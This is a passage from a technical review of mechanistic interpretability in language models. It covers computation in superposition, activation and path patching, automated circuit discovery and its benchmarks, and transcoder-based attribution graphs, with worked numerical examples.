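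Hänni and colleagues also proved that wide enough untrained networks with random weights make every AND readable. A probe, a readout trained to detect a named property, can therefore find a feature that the network never uses. So showing that a feature is present at both ends of a supposed connection isn't enough to establish the connection.

### Do trained networks compute this way?

A design shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Researchers have debated this using a toy network that Braun and colleagues built in 2025. It has 50 hidden neurons and receives 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time, and it should output the ReLU of each input. The simplest strategy is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest, with an average squared error of 0.0833 per active input. The trained network had a lower error and seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

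Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network also had a residual connection, which carried the inputs past the neurons through a set of slightly overlapping random directions. The researchers showed that this was equivalent to training the 50 neurons on a different target:

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

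The matrix M mixes each output with small amounts of the other inputs, and the network got its advantage from fitting this mixture. When M was set to zero, the advantage vanished. A network trained with the mixture lost its advantage immediately when training continued with the mixture removed. The trained weights are still not fully explained, but the experiments leave little reason to think that this network computes in superposition.

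*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), a later paper with the same senior author, showed that a small change could produce real computation in superposition. It removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.7. The squared errors add up to 1 and 0.98, so the two options are nearly equal. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48, which strongly favours spreading the error.

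With squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of what the simple strategy would give. Each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 features. When the researchers placed the activation values that one feature produces on another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always that of the second feature, so the network identifies a feature by which neurons are active. Interference also affects the network's outputs, which are systematically too low because shrinking them reduces the leakage into the outputs of inactive features.

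The dispute is therefore more about when computation in superposition arises than whether it can. Squared error doesn't always prevent it. Shi and colleagues describe an older toy network from Elhage's team that learned to compute the absolute values of sparse inputs with shared neurons. That network had a ReLU on each output, which could remove negative interference. The circuits also differ from task to task. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a network trained on pairwise ANDs, whereas the theoretical designs use sparse ones. Language models have a different loss and many layers, so we can't tell from these toy networks how much of a language model's computation happens in superposition.

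### How random are the directions in trained networks?

The estimate of 160 accidental connections assumed that every feature overlaps a little with every other. Trained networks may instead have a few strong overlaps and many that are close to zero. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. The squared overlaps add up to 3.5, close to the minimum of 3.33 for five directions in three dimensions, but the two groups don't interfere with each other. The paper proves that toy networks of the type Elhage's team introduced form groups like these when they run out of room.

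Ivanov and colleagues distinguish between two reasons for features to overlap. Interference is incidental if features, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", share space only because they rarely occur together. It is structural if the overlap represents a relationship between the features. The days of the week, for example, may lie on a circle that encodes their order. Prieto and colleagues found another useful overlap, between "December" and "Christmas". *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of useful overlap to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who saw the overlap between related concepts as the source of a network's ability to generalise.

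This makes tracing easier if interference stays within small groups, because accidental paths then can't spread through the whole network as they do in the random calculation. But it also makes tracing harder, because a tracer can't treat every overlap as noise. A virtual weight from "Monday" to a feature that reads "Tuesday" might be an accident of compression or part of how the network counts days, and the tracer can't tell which from the weight's size.

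In language models, the average overlap fits the calculation. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that produces the logits. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m as the models became wider, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. Random directions would give this result, but it isn't evidence that the directions are random, because when there are many more features than dimensions, 1/m is also close to the lowest average that any arrangement can reach. Separate groups like those of Ivanov and colleagues can reach it too. Distinguishing these arrangements would require looking at how the overlap is distributed among pairs of features.

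Liu and colleagues found that in toy networks, the overlaps between frequent features were usually more even than chance would produce, while rare features overlapped more. If language models do the same, most of the strong accidental connections will involve rare features, so connections involving rare features will be the least reliable for tracing.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) compares token embeddings across dozens of language models and finds two classes. In one, the similarities between embeddings cluster tightly around zero. In the other, which mostly contains narrower models, the average similarity is clearly positive, typically between 0.1 and 0.9. An average of 0.1 implies a mean squared similarity of at least 0.01, ten times what random directions would have in 1,000 dimensions. The paper concludes that models in this class do not use superposition in their embeddings, because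 such similar directions can't serve as separate signals.

Interference depends on the directions a network reads as well as those it writes. Suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. If it reads "cat" along (1, −0.75) and "happy" along (0, 1.25), each readout recovers its own feature exactly and picks up none of the other. With more features than dimensions, readouts can't all be exact, but Garg and colleagues constructed a case where nearly parallel write directions still allow accurate readouts. They started from nearly perpendicular directions, added one long vector to all the write directions, and added another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the read directions. The write directions are then all very similar, but each read direction has only a small dot product with the write directions of other features.

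Tokens are convenient for such measurements because the vocabulary lists them all, but no complete list exists for the features in the middle layers, where most tracing takes place. Researchers can compare the directions of learned features there, but the overlap they measure depends partly on the tool that produced the features, since a sparse autoencoder may split one feature of the network into several similar ones.

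## What goes wrong when a circuit is traced by changing neurons, heads and layers?

A network's architecture fixes its neurons, attention heads and layers in advance, so a researcher can change any of them and measure the effect on the output without first deciding which features the network represents. Most early circuit tracing in language models worked this way, and automated versions of the method are still widely used.

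### From one head to a whole circuit

The basic experiment is activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but give one unit, such as an attention head, the activation it had in the first run. The layers after it compute as usual.
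3. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", usually by the difference between the two logits.

If the answer changes to "Paris", the unit probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. The experiment also works in reverse. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that putting a corrupted value into a normal run tests whether the unit is necessary, and restoring the normal value in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

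The best-known early result comes from a 2023 study of GPT-2 Small by Wang and colleagues. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". According to the study, four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

Patching a head changes the input to every later component that reads its output. Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the signal only along chosen paths, so it can separate a head's direct effect on the model's output from its effect through a later head.

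In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with a method called ACDC. ACDC starts from a graph of all the connections between heads and MLP layers. It replaces each connection's value with the value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a set threshold. The connections that remain are the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model's output less closely.

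Testing connections one by one is slow. Pythia-410m, a fairly small model, has 80,581 of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation in the normal run, a′ is its value in the other run, and m is the output measure. The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes with a. The estimate is poor when that rate changes between a and a′. Suppose the input to a ReLU goes from −1 to 3. Its output rises by 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients, a refinement, averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. With five evenly spaced points ending at 3, the average is 0.8 and the estimate is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate to connections, and EAP-IG adds the averaging.

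### One neuron, two signals

All these methods treat a unit's activation as one thing to copy or leave alone. Suppose instead that two neurons hold two features, A and B:

neuron 1 = A + B

neuron 2 = A − B

A later neuron that uses A computes it as half the sum of the two activations, and one that uses B computes it as half the difference. The first prompt has A = 1 and B = 0, and the second has A = 0 and B = 1.

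| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second prompt | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| First prompt, neuron 1 patched | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First prompt, neuron 2 patched | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Patching neuron 1 changes nothing, because the loss of A and the gain of B cancel. The neuron looks irrelevant although both readings depend on it, and patching attributes the whole effect to neuron 2. Attribution patching gives the same wrong result, since a′ − a is zero.

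If only B differs, the second prompt has A = 1 and B = 1, and its neurons have the values 2 and 0. Patching neuron 1 into the first prompt gives 2 and 1, which raises the reading of A to 1.5 even though A is 1 in both prompts. Neuron 1 therefore appears relevant to A, and B appears to influence the reading of A. In normal operation B has no such influence, because neuron 2 cancels its contribution.

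These neurons are merely polysemantic, since the two features don't overlap. Patching both neurons together gives correct readings, but it changes both features at once, so it shows only that something in the layer matters.

Better prompts help, because if two prompts differ only in A, any change in neuron 1 comes from A. But a researcher has to think of B before holding it constant, and a language model may have hundreds of other features active. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit discovery, describes building well-matched prompt pairs as the practical bottleneck that has kept the field to a small set of standard tasks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that a standard score for patching experiments assumes that different variables occupy separate sets of neurons, which may not be true in real networks.

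### Patching a direction

If features are directions, it seems natural to patch a direction instead of a neuron. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h + (p′ − p)v

where p = v · h is the readout in the current run and p′ is the readout in the other run. In the example above, patching along A's direction changes A and leaves B alone.

Superposition can cause errors when a readout is copied from one prompt to another, even if the direction is exactly right. In the earlier example, three features lie at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. Suppose the first prompt contains only feature 1 and the second only feature 2. In the second prompt, the readout along direction 1 is −½ because the features overlap. Copying that value into the first prompt leaves the vector −½w₁, whereas removing feature 1 would have left zero. The readout along direction 3 is then ¼, although neither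 prompt contains feature 3.

In practice nobody knows the right direction, so researchers search for one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can find a direction the network does not use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

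h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through the third unit. The first unit varies with x, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output, but it is zero for every input. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for the input 5, although the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The patch uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second.

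This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, each layer's 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space have no effect on the layer's output. The researchers tested an MLP layer between the two groups of heads in Wang's circuit, where Wang had found no significant contribution. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed, with values above 100% meaning that the preference reversed.

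| What the researchers patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Changing the direction in the MLP layer has a far larger effect than changing the whole layer, but most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that can't affect later layers is removed. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect after the same removal.

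Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, since the model gets the task right 91.6% of the time. A patch can remove half of a slight preference without changing any answers. Makelov's group had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three patches that each remove half the preference would together reverse it.

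The reply also argues that a good direction can fail the test, because activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore. In the three-unit network, it calculates that the third unit's direction, which carries the signal, keeps only 20% of its effect once its disconnected part is removed. But that calculation leaves the remaining direction at its shortened length. The patching formula requires length 1, and at that length the remainders of this direction and the misleading one both have their full effect. Because there is a single output, both remainders point the same way, so we can't use this network to tell whether the test works.

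The two groups largely agree about GPT-2 Small. Wu and colleagues also found the position signal in the residual stream, where patching flipped about 70% of answers, and almost none of it in the MLP layer, where patching flipped 4%. The groups still disagree about how much a successful patch proves. The comparison with the whole MLP layer is good evidence that a direction found by optimising the output needs further tests before researchers treat it as part of the circuit.

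### Signals spread over several heads

The same reply contains evidence that single heads are too small a unit for some signals. Wu's group searched for the position signal in the outputs of the heads in layer 8. Changing the signal in any single head flipped no answers. Changing it in the two heads that Wang had singled out flipped fewer than 20% of answers, while changing it in the output of the whole attention layer flipped about 48%. A single head may still shift the logits without flipping an answer, but none carries enough of the signal to control the answer by itself.

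Two heads could together single out an answer that neither singles out alone. Suppose one head responds to "Texas" by adding 1 to the scores of Austin, Dallas and Houston, and another responds to "capital" by adding 1 to the scores of Austin, Paris and Rome. Austin scores highest, with 2, but removing either head leaves a three-way tie. If a layer stores more such signals than it has heads, the heads are in superposition. This is one reason for later attempts to split attention weights into parts that span several heads.

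A single head can also work differently on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which a name-copying head kept its general role but carried entirely different internal signals for different prompt templates.

Patching also misses redundant heads. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, patching one changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and describes it as the main weakness of causal methods. It cites the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes one.

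### Many circuits for one task

Redundancy also means that a search can stop at any of several circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this matters on a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of random words, then the start of that sequence again, and must predict the next word. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control group. Three samples for each combination of model and word group gave 75 circuits.

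The circuits looked specialised. Those for rare words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. But in the largest model, even two circuits from the same band shared on average only 39% of their combined connections, against 37% for different bands. And the differences hardly affected performance:

- Circuits did about as well on another sample from the same band as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.
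- Connections found for only one band helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own.
- In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions gave nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

The researchers also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests did detect a difference there, so the tests were probably not too weak. Because ACDC seems to choose somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable routes, a difference between two circuits it finds is poor evidence that the model uses two mechanisms.

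A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. A strict test keeps only the connections that the search selected, while a looser and more common test keeps every outgoing connection of any selected unit. For the connections shared by all five conditions, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 on the strict test and 0.51 to 0.99 on the loose one. In the largest model, the gap was 0.85. Even the strict test passes a head's whole output along each connection, so it can't show which of the head's features the circuit needs. The researchers say they did not test for specialisation at the level of features.

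The choice of prompts also determines what counts as one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on arithmetic, on the Mary and John task, and on an equal mixture of the two. Each circuit kept 5% of the model. In one model, the arithmetic circuit reproduced 92% of the model's behaviour on arithmetic but only 4% on the Mary and John task, and the Mary and John circuit showed the reverse pattern. The mixture gave a single circuit that reproduced 92% of the behaviour on arithmetic and 84% on the Mary and John task. Someone who saw only that result might take the circuit for one mechanism, although the separate circuits hardly work on each other's task.

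A search can even find an explanation in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In its own fairly modest demonstration, it passed 300 film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with random weights, and still found correlations and a trained readout that seemed to detect sentiment. A standard statistical correction should remove the correlations. For circuits, it relies on other work, including *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which enumerated the possible explanations of very small networks and found many incompatible ones, even for random networks. A search can find a circuit in a random network because any network responds differently to two different prompts, and pruning keeps the connections that carry the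 difference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on versions of the network with randomised weights. Twenty such versions are enough for a test at the usual 5% level. This test can show that a finding doesn't depend on training, but it gives no basis for choosing between several circuits that all work in the trained network.

### What the benchmarks measure

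Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a shared benchmark for these methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 Small and three larger models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks are the Mary and John task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. The score starts from a circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

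In this formula, m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component patched. A value of 1 means the circuit's logit difference in favor of the correct answer is as large as the full network's. The benchmark measures f for circuits of many sizes and averages its distance from 1, so lower scores are better. The researchers know the true circuit of one specially trained model. For that model, the score is instead the chance that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it.

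| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole units | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

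Exact patching takes the most compute, yet it does worse than random choice on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The compute it needs limited them to fewer examples, and it measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second reason can't fully explain the result, because a method that considers many connections at once did not come first either.

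Scores have since improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which one team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. The team matched or beat the best earlier score in four of the nine combinations of model and task it entered, and came within 0.03 of it in four more. In the ninth, Llama on multiple-choice questions about colours, it did worse, scoring 0.45 where plain EAP had scored 0.09. By September 2026, the version of *Matryoshka attribution* that scores connections was first on the leaderboard. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) then introduced a method that takes interactions between heads into account, but its untuned circuits still scored worse on the benchmark's faithfulness measure than those from *Matryoshka attribution*.

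The circuit with the higher faithfulness score is not always the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits found by the same method. On one set of tasks, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method (20.6% for ACDC). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also notes that the benchmark's circuits consist of whole heads and MLP layers, so a good score is little evidence of how well a method would trace single neurons or features.

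### What patching still does well

Patching acts on the network itself, whereas other methods train a second model to estimate features, and researchers then have to show that its errors don't matter. Patching can also narrow a search a great deal. Each of Bayat Makou's 75 circuits outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size. Removing the circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than half a percent in the other six.

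Learned features do not automatically do better. In a second part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for the variables that a model uses on a task, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. On easy science questions, interventions on selected coordinates of Gemma-2's activations had the predicted effect 82% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 70% for interventions on features from a sparse autoencoder.

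The main limit is the level of detail, because each connection in the circuit carries the entire output of a head or an MLP layer, with all the features mixed together. In the largest Pythia model that Bayat Makou's group studied, ACDC kept on average 2.8% of the connections, which is still about 2,250 for a simple copying task. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that locating a circuit is increasingly automatic, but explaining its parts still largely requires people.

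## How do attribution graphs trace learned features instead of units?

Even when a search identifies the right heads and MLP layers, each one still carries many features, so a more detailed trace needs smaller nodes. Learned features are the obvious choice. Sparse autoencoders can find them in any layer, but they don't explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Attribution graphs are designed largely to show those connections.

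### Circuits made of autoencoder features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Each autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the activations of the learned features, v₁, v₂ and so on are their directions, and b is a constant. The last term, ε, is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which was 1% to 15% of the variance. Including ε makes the equation exact, so the researchers could treat features and errors alike as nodes of the network and estimate their effects from gradients, as attribution patching does for units. For a connection from an earlier node u to a later node d, they multiplied two gradients:

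effect ≈ (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u′ − u)

As before, m is the output measure and u′ is the value of u in the other run.

They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because some of the nodes are error terms, each of which is an entire vector. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted the model.

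The circuit interpreted in detail handles sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". It has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. One pathway detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. The other carries the same information to the end of the intervening clause, using features that detect where such clauses begin and end.

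Even so, the finer nodes were useful. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then looked through the classifier's circuit and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to profession, which raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 88.5% without further training.

The method's weak point is the factor ∂d/∂u. When an MLP layer lies between two features, this gradient depends on which of the layer's neurons are active, and therefore on the input. Suppose the layer has one neuron, ReLU(f + g − 2), which reads two earlier features f and g, and a later feature reads the neuron's output. If f = 1 and g = 0, the neuron is off and the gradient with respect to f is zero. If f is still 1 but g = 3, the neuron is on and the gradient is 1. A real MLP layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and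 Dunefsky and colleagues point out that an autoencoder feature is usually a dense combination of very many of them. The gradient can therefore measure how much a connection mattered on one input, but no fixed number describes the connection across all inputs.

### How a transcoder bridges an MLP layer

Dunefsky's group avoided this problem by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder, which computes

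z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector x is the input to the MLP layer, and each entry of z is the activation of one learned feature. A feature reads from the direction in its row of W_enc, the encoder, and writes in the direction in its column of W_dec, the decoder. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the real layer's. The second pushes activations towards zero so that few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A sparse autoencoder can have the same form, differing only in its target.

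With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the nonlinear steps are inside the nodes, and the direct path from one feature to the next is linear. For two features on the same token, the contribution of the earlier feature s to the later feature t is

(activation of s) × (write direction of s · read direction of t)

The first factor depends on the input, while the second, a virtual weight, is fixed after training. Paths through attention heads also depend on the prompt's attention weights, which Dunefsky's method takes as given.

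The researchers tested how much they could learn from the fixed weights by choosing features at random and trying to work out what they respond to without looking at any text. They traced the inputs of one such feature, in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, back to the first layer. They then computed the dot product of each first-layer feature's read direction with every token embedding in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores indicate what a first-layer feature detects. On the current token, the strongest inputs came from features for semicolons. Other inputs came from features for years on the token before, surnames on the token before that, and an opening bracket a little earlier. The researchers guessed that the layer 8 feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. When they then looked at the text, they found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

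The transcoders also seemed to lose little compared with autoencoders. In a blind comparison, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. On GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, transcoders were at least as accurate as autoencoders for a given number of active features. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports similar results for a model that generates images.

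In one well-studied task, small sets of features also preserved more of a model's behaviour than equal numbers of neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to complete the second year with a number above 37. Dunefsky's group kept only the most variable features or neurons in the MLP layer that matters most for this task. Features did better than neurons up to about 23 of each, but adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply because it promoted all years equally.

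### Features that write to many layers

Using a separate transcoder for each layer can also make the trace longer. If several layers in a row strengthen the same signal, each transcoder needs its own feature for it, so the trace becomes a long chain of near-copies. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path ran through seven Copenhagen features in a row.

They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. At layer ℓ, the feature activations are

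aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features at all layers so far write to it:

ŷˡ = W_dec¹→ˡ a¹ + W_dec²→ˡ a² + … + W_decˡ→ˡ aˡ

W_dec²→ˡ, for example, contains the directions in which layer 2's features write to the output of layer ℓ. All the layers are trained together to minimise the sum of two losses:

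reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,iˡ‖ · aᵢˡ)

Here yˡ is the real MLP output, and W_dec,iˡ is the vector formed by joining all the write directions of feature i at layer ℓ. The constants λ and c are chosen before training. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly tracks the number of active features. Multiplying the activation by the length of W_dec,iˡ stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking a feature's activation and lengthening its write directions to compensate.

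All these write directions take up a lot of memory. Ameisen's team trained cross-layer transcoders for the 18-layer model from the "basketball" example. Seventeen of the model's layers have MLPs. A feature in the first of these has 17 write directions and a feature in the last has one, so the average is nine, compared with one in an ordinary transcoder. The largest cross-layer transcoder for this model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

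In return, the graphs became simpler. With 10 million features in each case, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Features in the first layer replaced the seven steps for Copenhagen. However, the shorter path may omit steps that the network takes one after another, which is one reason to check a graph against the network itself.

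### A replacement model for one prompt

Swapping every MLP layer for the transcoder's output gives a replacement model that runs on any text. Its errors build up from layer to layer, and it agreed with the 18-layer model's next token on only about half of the test prompts. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen's team therefore built a local replacement model in three steps:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and store its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the stream. Treat both as constants.
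2. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's features.
3. At every layer and token, add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output, also as a constant.

If the real output is (2, 1) and the transcoder gives (1.8, 1.1), the third step adds (0.2, −0.1). The local model then reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly, but only on this prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the error terms are specific to the input. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that always gave zero would match just as exactly, because the error terms would equal the full outputs.

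After these steps, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation function. Researchers can therefore treat the local model as one large network spanning all the tokens of the prompt, with fixed weights between features.

### Edges, and how to remove most of them

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token, the error terms, and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

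A_st = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_st is the weight between the two in the local model. Since a cross-layer feature writes to several layers, w_st is a sum:

w_st = Σ_ℓ r · (M_ℓ d_ℓ)

The sum covers every layer that s writes to before t reads the stream. At layer ℓ, s writes in direction d_ℓ, t reads from direction r, and M_ℓ combines all the linear routes from d_ℓ to r. Some routes stay in one token's stream, and others pass through attention heads, using the attention weights recorded on the prompt. Only the part of w_st that comes from routes within one token's stream is the same for every prompt, apart from the rescaling.

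The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, the number that goes into its activation function. Suppose a feature in layer 5 has a threshold of 1 and three incoming edges:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A, same token | 4 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature B, earlier token | 3 | 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.6 |

Feature A writes to layers 3 and 4, with dot products of 0.3 and 0.2, and contributes 2.0 to the target's preactivation. Feature B reaches the target through one attention head, with an attention weight of 0.8 and a virtual weight of −0.5, and contributes −1.2. The error term contributes 0.6, which is the dot product of its vector with the target's read direction. The preactivation is 2.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.4, which is above the threshold, so the activation is also 1.4.

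Removing feature B would raise the activation from 1.4 to 2.6, as its edge suggests. Removing the error term would lower the preactivation to 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall to 0 even though the edge is only 0.6. The edges divide up a feature's input exactly, but they don't always predict the effect of removing a source. Error terms also have no incoming edges, so any part of a trace that reaches one ends there.

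Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, far too many to read. Ameisen's team removed most of them by estimating each node's influence on the output. They took the absolute values of the edges and rescaled them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the table, features A and B and the error term then have shares of 53%, 32% and 16%. The influence of one node on another is the product of the shares along a path, added up over all paths. If the target supplies 40% of the input to the answer's logit, feature A influences the answer by 0.53 × 0.4, or about 21%, through this path. With the shares in a matrix A, the total for every pair of nodes is

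B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A covers paths of one length. The pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, it typically left a tenth of the nodes and lost only 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. Because it uses absolute values, two large edges that cancel each other can both survive.

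A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers simplified it further by hand, grouping features that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". They tried to automate this by clustering, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this manual work.

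### From "National Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

Ameisen's team introduced their method with an invented organisation, so that the model could not have memorised the answer. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary.

The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On the token "Digital", three features respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the first letter matters here, so the researchers grouped the three. This group has positive edges to features on the last token that promote a D in the right position of an acronym. Features on "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. The letter features then feed others that promote "DA" followed by another letter, and finally the whole token "DAG". Other features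 detect that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym has already begun with N, and these also add to the score of "DAG".

Attention heads carry information from the three words to the last token, where features that use it promote the individual letters. Each word group also has a direct edge to the logit, which represents the part of its signal that attention heads deliver without an MLP layer in between.

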